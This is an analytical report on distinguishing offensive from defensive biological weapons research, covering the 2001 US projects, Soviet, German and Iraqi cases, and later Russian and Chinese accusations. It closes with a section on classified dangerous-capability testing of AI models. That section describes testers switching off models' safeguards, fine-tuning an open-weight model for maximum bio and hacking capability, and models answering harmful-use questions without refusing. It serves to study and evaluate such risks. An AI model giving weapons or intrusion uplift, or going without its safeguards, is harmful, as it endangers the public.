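The secrecy would have mattered less if outsiders could have recognised defensive work when they saw it. In 1970, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Milton Leitenberg looked for features that might distinguish offensive from defensive research on germs, and military from civilian research. He recalls in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that he decided it was perhaps possible to tell them apart, but that an observer's conclusion depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme.

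He called this larger purpose the programme's "intent", and the word caught on. He also admits that it made the reasoning circular. Analysts will see the same work as a vaccine experiment or as preparation for an attack depending on whether they trust the United States. They cannot then use the experiment as evidence of the programme's purpose, because they have already assumed the answer.

Officials had no better way to tell defensive from offensive work than to judge its intent. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk complained that a distinction based only on intent invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, who helped run the Pentagon's growing biodefense programme, replied that a better definition might be impossible.

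Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out the 86 that looked most like offensive work. They judged that 51 of these could lead to new weapon agents and 23 to agents that defeat vaccines. The projects' official goals were vaccines, diagnosis and treatment. Leitenberg repeatedly asked the two how they had sorted the projects and never got a detailed answer. He thinks their figures might show that the work really was useful for both defence and offence, or how easily a weapons programme could pass as defence, or simply what people conclude when they already suspect the programme's intent.

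The US government made similar judgments about other countries. In 2005 the State Department said that work described in openly published Chinese military papers, on how germs behave in air, could serve an offensive programme. Enemark points out that the American threat-assessment centre at Fort Detrick was planning similar research. Tucker thinks that if Iran had secretly carried out the three American projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty.

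Such accusations were also less certain than they sounded. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) found that official American estimates of the number of countries with offensive programmes had fallen by a quarter to a third from a peak of about 13 in mid-2001. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2004) argues that states tend to misjudge their opponents' biological weapons and intentions, and that secrecy makes this considerably worse.

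### Two lists of warning signs

An observer might be able to tell defensive from offensive work by looking at buildings, equipment, people and quantities instead of single experiments. Russian and US intelligence services drew up lists of such signs in 1993.

Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, presented the Russian list in Moscow on 28 January, according to PIR Center's *Intelligence Reported Accurately*. It was part of the service's first public report, which found that 16 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or were on the way to acquiring them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Former KGB Details Nuclear Arms Spread*. The report listed twelve signs of a germ weapons programme. Leitenberg notes that these signs would always have identified the Soviet programme. They describe a huge national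 effort at full scale and include an unexplained outbreak of disease like the one at Sverdlovsk.

The American list, from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, compared about forty features of a weapons plant with those of a "legitimate facility" under five headings: money and staff, buildings and security, technical matters, safety, and the flow of materials. For example, a weapons plant would have military funding, guard towers and machinery for filling munitions, while a legitimate facility would have private funding, staff badges and machinery for filling bottles.

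Leitenberg considers this list a reasonable way to tell a weapons plant from a drug company. But the question about the American projects was whether they were defensive or offensive, and the list has no column for a defensive military laboratory, which also has military money, guards, dangerous microbes and nothing to sell.

### The American projects, sign by sign

The table compares the twelve Russian signs with what is publicly known about each project.

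| Russian warning sign | Model bomb | Germ factory | Modified anthrax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training troops or saboteurs to use germ weapons | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Specialists with experience of germ weapons and protection | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Building high-containment laboratories | No evidence | No | Possibly, since the work would need one |
| Secret research or secret military facilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
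| Vaccine production and stocks beyond peacetime needs | No | No | Not in itself, but it concerned a vaccine for all troops |
| Fermenters above 50 litres, or 200 litres in total | No evidence | No, exactly 50 litres | No evidence |
| Unusual outbreaks of dangerous disease | No | No | No |
| Buying germs, production equipment or delivery systems | Yes, the CIA tried to buy a bomblet | Yes | Arguably, the Pentagon asked Russia for the strain |
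| Work on microbes with no civilian explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work to create carriers of disease, or special culture media | No evidence | Arguably, for the media | Arguably |
| Equipment for one specialised treatment of live microbes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Equipment for studying how germs behave in air | Yes | No evidence | Unknown |

Five signs clearly fit at least one project, and all five fit the model bomb. The germ factory in Nevada narrowly misses the fermenter sign. The Russian threshold is "more than 50" litres, and the original New York Times report on the plant gave its fermenter's capacity as 50 litres, as quoted in emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), a blog post about an army site in Utah.

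An outsider judging the whole country could also count the army's high-containment laboratories and anthrax vaccination programme as signs of offensive work. The vaccination programme had cost more than $250 million over six years, according to Koblentz, although by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the course. Soldiers seldom encounter anthrax in peacetime, so the programme was designed to exceed peacetime needs. But an army would vaccinate its troops whether it planned to use anthrax or feared an anthrax attack.

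The anthrax letters of 2001 also caused an unusual outbreak, although nothing connects them with the three projects. The U.S. Army's public article *New fermenters give boost to biological agent defense at Dugway* describes fermenters of up to 1,000 litres. They grow harmless simulants for testing defensive equipment, but the largest is twenty times the Russian threshold and twice the 500 litres on the American list.

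Battelle, which tested the bomblet and was to make the anthrax, is harder to check against the American list because so little about its secret work is public. The military and intelligence funding for these contracts matches the list's signs of a weapons plant. Another sign, a high proportion of soldiers on the staff, does not match, since Battelle was a civilian research contractor with many clients. The list also includes salaries, foreign training, languages and the ratio of scientists to technicians, which outsiders do not know for the teams involved.

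In the list's buildings and security category, Battelle's classified work presumably required clearances and controlled access. The bomblet tests also needed a place to measure how a simulant spread, similar to the test chambers on the list. The government separately had the large aerosol chambers that it left out of its declarations. But nobody has reported quarantine quarters, refrigerated bunkers, or a railway or heavy-truck route for moving filled weapons.

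The technical signs are mixed. The bomblet held only harmless material, but the anthrax would have been dangerous. The list also separates tests meant to kill animals from tests meant to protect them, but a vaccine trial against a new strain could look like either to a visitor who saw only dead animals. Somebody must have filled the model bomb with simulant, but there is no report of machinery for filling weapons.

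Safety features are the least useful signs of offensive work. A responsible laboratory handling the modified anthrax would have filters on outgoing air, decontamination showers, special waste treatment and trained medical staff, all of which would count against it, while a careless weapons plant might lack them. Iraq's germ weapons programme had no laboratory at the highest level of containment, so an inspector who looked only for one would have missed the programme.

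Under the flow of materials, the list includes large fermenters, bulk storage in bunkers and special buildings for munitions. None of these appears in the accounts of Battelle's work, and the planned gram or less of anthrax would not have required them.

The Nevada plant would have looked mostly defensive by the American list. It had military money and no commercial product, but it used harmless strains, its fermenter was a tenth of the size on the list, and it had no reported weapons-filling equipment. However, both lists describe large state programmes, and a small plant able to make enough anthrax for an attack might go unnoticed. Koblentz cites an earlier congressional estimate of $10 million for a simple germ plant, about six times what he says the Pentagon's cost. The Pentagon kept secret what it learned about detecting the plant, so the government may have a better list than the public.

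Leitenberg would add an intelligence agency's involvement as a sign, which neither list includes. The Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons programmes both began under intelligence services. In 1975 investigators also found that the CIA had kept small amounts of many germs and toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy American stocks. This sign would count against the model bomb and the anthrax plan. It is a good reason for closer oversight, but it does not show whether the work is offensive, because an intelligence agency also has an ordinary reason to study an enemy's weapon.

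### The German tularemia strain

Three months before the American disclosures, a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing from defensive into offensive work. Its most striking evidence was a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease people can catch from animals. The group said the laboratories had given the strain a gene for antibiotic resistance.

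The strain was nominally resistant to antibiotics, but the Germans had not altered it. Leitenberg learned that it already carried two resistance genes when they received it from Sweden's defence research laboratory, a leading centre for work on tularemia. Molecular biologists routinely use such genes as markers to track the material they are studying. One of the two genes was left over from earlier work and incomplete, so it may no longer have had any effect. The other helped to preserve a gene that made the bacteria glow. Both were genes for resistance to drugs that doctors do not prefer for treating the disease.

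The Sunshine Project had also charged that all vaccine work had offensive uses, that the laboratories' samples of dangerous germs amounted to stocks, and that their research on botulinum toxin included preparations for making large quantities. Leitenberg dismisses the first two charges because they would put every country with a vaccine laboratory under suspicion. He considers the toxin charge disputable because the answer depends on why the researchers needed the information.

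The group later accepted that resistance markers were common and said that an aggressive intention by the German army "can surely be excluded". It still wanted the army to destroy the bacteria and stop developing vaccines.

The origin of the strain and the type of drugs are good evidence that the accusation was wrong, and neither requires trusting Germany. But Leitenberg also observes that nobody has ever suspected the Swedish laboratory of offensive work. That argument relies on Sweden's reputation, so it is a small example of the circularity he describes. If the same strain, with the same markers, had come from a laboratory in Iran, many Western analysts would probably have been slower to accept the innocent explanation.

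### The Soviet vaccinia work

In the Soviet case, the two sides agreed about much of the experiment but not its purpose. Scientists at Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, had put genes from a virus that causes brain inflammation into vaccinia, the relatively mild virus used in smallpox vaccine. Vector's officials said they wanted a better vaccine against the brain disease because the existing ones had side effects or gave weak protection.

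Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet weapons programme, called Vector's explanation a cover story. He said the scientists were using vaccinia as a stand-in for smallpox to practise for a weapon. When Leitenberg put Vector's explanation to him, Alibek repeated the charge and said he knew the purpose because the experiments had been planned while he was in that post.

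Vector's explanation described a common scientific practice. Researchers around the world use vaccinia to carry genes from other microbes in experimental vaccines, and American army scientists did so in the 1980s. One of them, Joel Dalrymple, lectured on his work in Novosibirsk, and scientists from Vector, about 20 kilometres away, attended. In 2002 a British newspaper described similar vaccine research as work on a smallpox virus with anthrax genes, but the virus was almost certainly vaccinia.

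Alibek's account is also plausible, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which he helped to direct. Leitenberg thinks such a weapons project almost certainly existed, but he does not know how far it got, and American researchers doubted that it was feasible. Leitenberg concludes that the two contradictory statements cannot settle the dispute about this particular experiment. The purposes could also have overlapped, with some scientists working on a vaccine while their superiors had a weapon in mind.

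Alibek's evidence came from his position in the organisation, where he could have seen plans and heard orders, not from the experiment. Such testimony can help outsiders avoid circular reasoning because it bears directly on purpose. But defectors can be mistaken or have reasons to exaggerate, and Leitenberg points to the bad information that informants supplied about Iraq before the 2003 war.

### Signs that separate the two kinds of work

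Colonel Huxsoll's 1989 Senate testimony included a diagram of how defensive and offensive work diverge. Basic research looks much the same in both. Later, vaccine developers try to weaken or kill the microbe, while weapon makers want it to stay dangerous and need far more of it. The diagram works well for vaccines but less well for threat assessment, in which defenders deliberately copy some of the steps in making a weapon.

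Quantity is still the most useful sign of offensive work. Factories able to make tons of agent have no defensive explanation, and one specialist told Leitenberg that even 50 or 100 pounds would be definite evidence of an offensive programme. The Nevada plant's two pounds of simulant and the planned gram of anthrax are both far below that amount, but governments have never agreed on a threshold. A vaccine factory can look almost identical to a weapons plant from outside, so an inspector would need its production records as well as a tour.

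A line for filling large numbers of munitions is also hard to explain as defence, and so is training troops to attack with germs. No public account of the three projects includes either, which is strong evidence that the United States was not using the projects to prepare an arsenal. The evidence about munitions would be weaker if the unconfirmed report of hundreds of bomblets at Edgewood were true.

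These signs appear late, however. A government in the first years of a weapons programme would have no filling line or trained troops, so these signs could not distinguish it from one that never intended to build weapons.

Some specialists think the signs of offensive work appear earlier, when a programme moves from research to development. But a dispersal device alone can be ambiguous. United Nations inspectors judged that an Iraqi device for spraying germs from aircraft was part of a weapons programme, because Iraq had also made and stored agents in bulk. In 2002 the US army advertised for a contractor to develop and operate devices for spreading powders, liquids and microbes. An outsider would need to know what else the army was making before concluding that these devices were also part of a weapons programme.

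### What inspectors could see

Inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the draft protocol would have granted, yet they argued for years about what one factory, Al-Hakam, was for. It stood in the desert about 60 kilometres south of Baghdad and had guard towers, widely spaced buildings and underground cold stores. Iraq said the factory made animal feed. On the first visit, in September 1991, the inspector David Kelly was fairly sure that it was a germ weapons plant, but colleagues interpreted the same features differently.

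A second team visited in 1994 and found that Iraq's explanations did not match the equipment, but the team's leaders still doubted that the site was a weapons plant. That May, a panel of consultants sided with the analysts who thought it was, but United Nations staff in New York remained divided into the autumn. Richard Spertzel, the chief biological inspector, later described the evidence as "fragmentary" but said it "collectively could not be explained except by a weapons program". Iraq's repeated lies were an important part of that evidence. Inspection eventually worked because the inspectors could return, compare records and test one explanation against another.

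Inspectors can learn much less from a short visit. In 1993 British and American experts visited four Russian sites. Three were reserve factories for producing germ weapons before a war, and their huge fermenters suggested that purpose, although some equipment could have had civilian uses. The fourth was a research institute with no large production equipment, bunkers or filling lines. After seeing two floors of one building, an experienced American visitor concluded from the laboratories' layout that the work was offensive. He may have been right, but he already had good reason to suspect the institute, and another government could hardly have checked a judgment based on layout.

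A visit can also produce false reassurance. In May 2002 the United States accused Cuba of at least a limited offensive research effort, without publishing its evidence, and Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutes were open. That October an American research group, the Center for Defense Information, toured nine facilities in three days. Cuba had named eleven relevant institutes in its reports to treaty members, but the group saw only five of them and missed two of the four with high-containment laboratories. The group had said from the start that it was not conducting an inspection, so its tour could neither support the American charge nor clear Cuba.

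Inspections offered a more systematic method. Between 1993 and 2000, during the protocol talks, fifteen countries reported on practice inspections of vaccine plants, research laboratories and biodefense sites. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a few limited visits to American facilities but did not publicise the results.

Inspectors with similar access could have settled some of the arguments about the American projects. In Nevada they could have taken samples to confirm that the bacteria were harmless, and looked for storage or filling equipment. At Battelle they could have counted the bomblets and seen which parts were missing. Outsiders have had to rely on anonymous officials for these facts. Inspectors could not have ruled on whether Article I allows a model bomb, but governments could at least have debated that question knowing what had been built.

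Outsiders would have needed American permission to inspect American sites, and Leitenberg did not expect them to get it. He thought that if the United States asked to inspect a suspected site on a Cuban military base, Cuba would demand to visit an American one, and the United States would certainly refuse. Several people with long experience in British, American, Swedish and Russian biodefense told him that the best evidence of a defensive programme was a government's willingness to show any foreign visitor the site and explain the work.

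## How other states reacted, then and since

Critics of the three American projects feared that some governments, unable to tell whether the research was defensive, would copy it or do worse. Rosenberg warned in 2003 of a covert international arms race, with each side claiming that its work was defensive. Some historical evidence bears on this fear, but most of it concerns what governments said rather than what they did in their laboratories.

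### What the security dilemma predicts

The fear is based on the security dilemma Tucker described, in which one state's defensive steps lead others to respond in kind. This can leave all of them worse off even though none wanted a conflict.

According to Koblentz, governments without reliable information tend to plan for the worst, so as more countries build up their biodefense, others may feel threatened and find "a justification for initiating or continuing a biological weapons program".

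A rival's biodefense could be a "justification" for germ weapons in two senses. It might frighten a government into believing that it needs them, or it might give an excuse to a government that already wanted them. Only the first case is a security dilemma, though the two would look much the same from outside.

Waiting for better evidence is risky because the attacker has the advantage in biological warfare. By Koblentz's figures, a government needs eight to ten years and $300–400 million to develop a vaccine, but only two or three years to turn a microbe into a weapon. A government that waited until it was sure of a rival's intentions could be years behind.

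Tucker adds that rivals may start similar research for fear that American work on future threats will lead to breakthroughs that leave them at a disadvantage. Even if they mean their research to be defensive, it could gather momentum and eventually become offensive. Tucker thought the post-2001 security rules had made this more likely, since measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory also make it harder for foreigners to learn what goes on there.

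If Koblentz and Tucker are right, foreign governments should have noticed the three projects, felt threatened by them, and begun or expanded work of their own.

An older example shows that mistaken fear of an enemy can produce real weapons. Hitler had forbidden the development of germ weapons, but Koblentz notes that the Allies' mistaken fear of a German programme spurred crash programmes of their own, offensive as well as defensive. However, the Allies had misread German intentions in general and were not reacting to German biodefense, so this example supports only the second half of the argument.

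### The reaction in 2001

Russia objected on 5 September, the day after the New York Times story. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that Alexander Gorbovsky of Russia's Munitions Agency said countries could develop vaccines against biological weapons but that "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation". The complaint was odd because Russia's own scientists had created the strain. It was also aimed at the project with the best legal defence, which the Pentagon had not yet carried out. His remark did not cover the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomb, where the legal case against the United States was much stronger.

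European governments said nothing in public. Brugger reported the following month that the European Union had not officially discussed the disclosures. But one European official told him that many Europeans were concerned, because other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as legitimate biodefense. The official said the United States would have been the first to make accusations if it had found such projects elsewhere. He or she expected Western governments to raise the matter privately.

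These governments already had a grievance because they had strongly supported the draft protocol that the United States rejected in July. The same official thought that the disclosures might make it harder for Washington to win support for its alternative proposals at the treaty's review conference in November, but that the attacks of 11 September could soften the criticism.

The attacks came a week after the article. Rosenberg writes that American allies said privately that they would have shown their consternation openly if sympathy had not overshadowed their anger. That is plausible, although she was a committed critic of the projects and does not name the allies. The allies could also have protested in the week before the attacks. That was little time for governments that usually consult one another first, but enough for a single foreign minister to comment.

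Germany and Australia briefly defended the American programme at the Geneva negotiations, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Only Iran and China criticised it, and their criticism was mild and oblique. Their restraint is surprising, because both had much to gain from embarrassing the United States. At the review conference, the United States itself made an issue of other countries' alleged violations.

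A statement from India in July 2002 fits the European official's prediction. R. V. Swamy, a senior official in the country's military research organisation, announced that India had tested some biological and chemical agents. He said that India did not make biological weapons but needed small amounts of these substances to develop safeguards, and that "no convention stops us from doing that". The Pentagon had said much the same about its anthrax plan ten months earlier. But Swamy is not reported to have mentioned the American projects, and India had its own reasons to study germ weapons, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

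None of these accounts identifies a government that started or expanded a weapons programme because of the disclosures. This counts against the prediction, but less than it otherwise would, because a government that made such a decision would hide it. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme until 1989, when information from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik led them to double their estimate of the number of its facilities.

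### Chinese doubts before the disclosures

Some governments distrusted American biodefense well before the three projects became public. In April 2001 Long Zhou, an arms-control official in China's foreign ministry, told a meeting in Beijing that "Defensive BW research can easily be offensive." (BW stands for biological warfare or biological weapons.) Another Chinese official had said informally during the protocol talks that there was basically no difference between defensive and offensive research.

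Leitenberg infers from such remarks that Chinese officials believed the United States had an offensive programme. Chinese military authors wrote that the Americans had continued biological weapons research after 1969 and kept a "latent capability" through the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. In the protocol talks, China was keen to make the United States declare all its biodefense activities and facilities.

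The evidence behind this belief was poor. A member of a military chemical institute in Beijing cited a 1998 interview in which Hans Mark, a senior Pentagon official, supposedly said that the United States needed to research offensive biological and chemical weapons. The interview exists, but Leitenberg found nothing in it about biological or chemical weapons. He was puzzled that a large country with many qualified scientists, and an embassy whose staff could work freely in Washington, was so badly informed.

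Chinese officials may still have sincerely believed what their own experts told them. If so, the American disclosures would have confirmed a suspicion they already held. But the Chinese authors were writing about a laboratory whose work was mostly unclassified. So greater openness about the secret projects would probably not have changed their minds, though it would have deprived them of their best evidence.

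### What Soviet leaders believed after 1969

The Soviet Union is the most important test of the security dilemma in biology, because it built an enormous weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) tries to explain why. The Soviet documents remain secret, and the scientists who later talked to researchers had not been senior enough to know how the leadership made decisions, so the account relies on a good deal of informed inference.

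He dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. By then the Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons for about forty years, so American behaviour after 1969 cannot explain why it first wanted them. But it might explain why Soviet leaders chose to expand the programme, using new genetic engineering techniques, just as their main rival was closing its own.

The United States disposed of its germ weapons in front of American and foreign journalists. In August 1972 it also let four Soviet officials, led by health minister Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons laboratories being converted to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building was still much as the army had left it, and a reporter for *Science* wondered whether the visitors suspected that the old work was continuing.

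All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was carrying out offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners may have believed it, because they got their news from the state press and their secret information from the KGB and its military counterpart, the GRU.

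He doubts that the heads of those two services were deceived, because they would have seen the raw intelligence, which he thinks must have shown that the American programme was over. But the GRU often exaggerated American strength in its reports to the Soviet general staff, which used the figures to win money for new weapons. Officials who wanted to argue that the Americans had really stopped would have had little information to support their case.

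Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, was one of two men with particular reasons to want a bigger programme. He saw that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He may never have said this, but the former weapons scientists largely agreed that he did more than anyone to win over the leadership.

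The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and faced colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had lied and moved their weapons work into private companies and universities. The claim was useful because it was hard to disprove. Publicly closing a military laboratory would not refute it, and might even seem to confirm it.

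Smirnov could point to a doctor's article, published in a US Army journal in 1970, on "ethnic weapons", germs designed to harm particular racial groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article in a military journal would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may well have assumed the same was true in America. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals said that the Pentagon had long been working on genetic weapons. But that article appeared several years after the decision, so it is evidence only of what Soviet officers later believed, or wanted others to believe.

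The toxins that the CIA kept despite Nixon's order cannot explain the decision, because they were not revealed until 1975, four years after the secret order that created Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the new programme.

Suspicion of the United States therefore helped to win support for the Soviet programme and to motivate some of the people who worked in it. It is much less clear that suspicion caused the programme, since Soviet planners wanted to match any new Western technology, the biologists wanted money, and the general wanted to save his directorate. The case also does not fit Koblentz and Tucker's argument very closely, because the Soviet briefers described a hidden American weapons programme that did not exist, rather than misreading a real defensive one.

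### The American deception

American intelligence may have deliberately made Soviet suspicions worse. Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the FBI and the CIA, passed Moscow false reports that the United States was running a clandestine germ weapons programme despite Nixon's renunciation. Garthoff (2000) described the operation in *Polyakov's Run*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Around the time the reports arrived, in January 1973, the Soviet leadership stepped up its work on germ weapons.

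Leitenberg and Zilinskas also discuss the deception in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the book shows that the programme's scientists eventually produced germs that could escape detection and anthrax that resisted several drugs.

The order to create Biopreparat dates from 1971, so if the deception's false reports arrived in 1972 or 1973, they could have encouraged the new programme but not started it. If they began earlier, they could have mattered more. But a leadership already committed to a large and illegal programme may not have needed much encouragement.

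The deception weakens one part of Zilinskas's account. He assumes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended, because they could see the raw reports. But some of those reports came from an American agent who told them it was continuing. At least a few senior officials may therefore have sincerely and reasonably believed that it was.

The operation may also have affected how Moscow took American assurances in 2001. Garthoff's article appeared in September 2000, a year before the New York Times disclosed the three projects. Any Russian official who had read it knew that American intelligence had once tried to persuade Moscow that the United States was cheating on its promise to give up germ weapons. Such an official had some reason to doubt the White House when it said that a secret copy of a Soviet germ bomb was purely defensive.

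### Russian charges from 1998 to 2013

Russian accusations against the United States resumed in the late 1990s, before the disclosures. Leitenberg (2021) lists them in *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021*. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneev, who had run the Soviet military's germ weapons directorate, revived the story that a foreign military laboratory had created AIDS. A year later he suggested that foreigners had sent the Colorado beetles damaging Russian potatoes, repeating a tale from East European propaganda of the 1950s.

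The disclosures of September 2001 gave such people much better material. They revealed an American copy of a Soviet germ bomb, which the White House had not denied. Yet Yevstigneev was still talking about the beetles in an interview that November.

None of the Russian statements in the chronology between 1998 and July 2013 cites the bomblet, the germ factory or the modified anthrax. Russian scientists and politicians instead said that SARS was man-made and that bird flu was an American plot. In 2007 Nikolai Patrushev, the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, reportedly told President Putin that Western medical centres, including Harvard's school of public health, were helping to develop genetic weapons for use against Russians. Soviet officials had told much the same story in the 1970s, claiming that weapons work was hidden in universities.

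A few months later a reporter asked General Vladimir Filippov, who commanded Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, whether any country was developing biological weapons. He replied that there was no official evidence of this. His reply is perhaps the most telling Russian statement of the period, because he was the serving officer responsible for the subject, had no obvious reason to protect the United States, and spoke six years after the three projects became public. Either he did not regard the projects as weapons development or he thought they had ended.

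From 2009 the charges focused on the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory near the airport in Tbilisi, Georgia. The United States had built it under a programme that converts former Soviet weapons facilities to civilian use. In 2012 Gennady Onishchenko, Russia's chief sanitary inspector, accused Georgia of spreading African swine fever into southern Russia as "economic subversion". In July 2013 he called the centre a direct violation of the BWC, a day after Russia's foreign ministry raised similar concerns in its reply to an American report that questioned Russia's compliance.

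The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which supported these Georgian facilities, had also built the secret germ factory in Nevada. This link would have made strong propaganda, but the Russian officials in the chronology did not use it.

The centre's director, Amiran Gamkrelidze, responded by inviting Onishchenko to see the laboratory, but nobody came. A government that truly feared a weapons plant near its border would have had good reason to accept, even if it expected its hosts to hide things. Leitenberg concludes that the charges are all false and that the Russian government knows it. His view deserves particular weight because he had been one of the harshest critics of the American projects.

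Some people who repeated the charges may have believed them. A Georgian journalist wrote in 2011, on a website that Leitenberg describes as a Russian proxy, that many local people expected the Americans to hide weapons behind harmless-looking research, because they remembered the Soviet Union doing the same. The article contained falsehoods, but this suspicion was reasonable for people with that history.

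### Ukraine and Fort Detrick

Russia made its most serious charges after invading Ukraine in February 2022, when it said the United States had been running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had supported laboratories there, as it had in Georgia, and described the work as securing dangerous germs and detecting outbreaks.

Russia used both of the treaty's complaint procedures. Under Article V it called a consultative meeting, held in Geneva in August and September 2022, which ended without agreement on whether Russia's questions had been answered. It then became the first member to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for a Russian proposal to set up a commission to investigate, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

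Russia based its complaint mainly on documents about the Ukrainian laboratories, and it also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected insects. It did not base the complaint on the 2001 disclosures, including the revelation that the CIA had built a model bomb.

China's accusations have centred on Fort Detrick, home of the army's main biodefense laboratory. After American politicians suggested that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, Chinese officials demanded that the United States open Fort Detrick to international investigators. In August 2021 China's ambassador in Geneva asked the World Health Organization to investigate the base. The following March, the Chinese foreign ministry supported Russia's questions about Ukraine and said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. In April 2025 the Chinese government argued in a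 white paper that the pandemic might have started in the United States, less than two weeks after the White House put up a web page blaming the Wuhan laboratory.

These charges too concern the pandemic and present-day laboratories, not the three projects. Chinese and Russian diplomats do regularly bring up the American rejection of the draft protocol in July 2001. It serves them better than the bomblet because nobody disputes that it happened, and many of America's allies opposed the rejection at the time.

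### Telling fear from advantage

James Leonard said that marginal violations become big issues only when somebody takes them up for extraneous reasons. Russia had such a reason in 2022 because it was looking for ways to justify an invasion, and China had one because it wanted to turn attention away from Wuhan. Leonard did not foresee that the two governments would pass over the real, arguable violation and make other charges against the United States instead.

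The timing of the accusations suggests that politics motivated them more than concern about laboratories did. Russia made its accusations in reply to an American report in 2013 and during a war in 2022, and China made its in response to American claims about the pandemic. Russia's failure to accept Georgia's invitation also suggests a political motive. China's demand for access to Fort Detrick is a little different, because a worried government would ask to inspect a laboratory, though the demand would also be convenient for a government that expected to be refused.

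Sincere fear is easier to find among people with less power. The Soviet scientists in their compulsory briefings and the Georgians who remembered Soviet cover stories had some reason to believe what they heard. The Chinese officials of 2001 may also have been sincere, since they had voiced their doubts before the disclosures, in remarks that drew little attention and brought them no obvious advantage.

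The motives of the ten countries that abstained in the Security Council are less clear. They included American allies such as Norway, as well as India, Brazil and Kenya. They may have doubted the evidence, disliked the proposed commission or wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers. By abstaining, they neither supported nor rejected Russia's charges.

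## Classified testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

The Pentagon built its germ factory in Nevada to learn what a small group could do with equipment anyone can buy. Governments and AI companies now test AI models for a similar reason, to learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Specialists call this dangerous-capability testing. Part of it is classified in the United States, and since June 2026 officials have held back much of the rest as well.

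### How the tests work

The simplest test is an exam in which specialists write questions that bear on a dangerous task and testers count how many the model answers correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such exam, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and announced it in October 2026. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly.

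Testers mainly want to measure uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. An exam measures this only indirectly, because a beginner given the right answer can still fail to carry out the experiment.

Testers also check whether a model will answer dangerous requests. Companies train their models to refuse such requests and add filters, so a model can do well on an exam and still be of little use to an attacker. Scale found that models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

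To test hacking ability, testers can let a model carry out an attack in a simulated network. One such exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, used it in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) to compare a new Chinese model with the leading American ones. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary user would not get the same help. The simulated network has no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

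Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a germ weapon. The nearest substitute is a laboratory trial with beginners. Researchers randomly choose which beginners may use an AI model and which have only the ordinary internet, give both groups the same laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, and compare how many people in each group succeed. This is much better evidence of uplift than an exam. But a trial can take months, by which time companies have released stronger models, and working with harmless organisms doesn't test whether people could handle a dangerous one without falling ill.

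Some testers deliberately make a model more dangerous to measure the worst case. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made the kind of model it was worried about, training versions of gpt-oss to be as capable in biology and hacking as its researchers could make them. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI published the study, and the result contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The finding is reassuring only if outsiders could not do much better than OpenAI's staff.

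### What Executive Order 14409 set up

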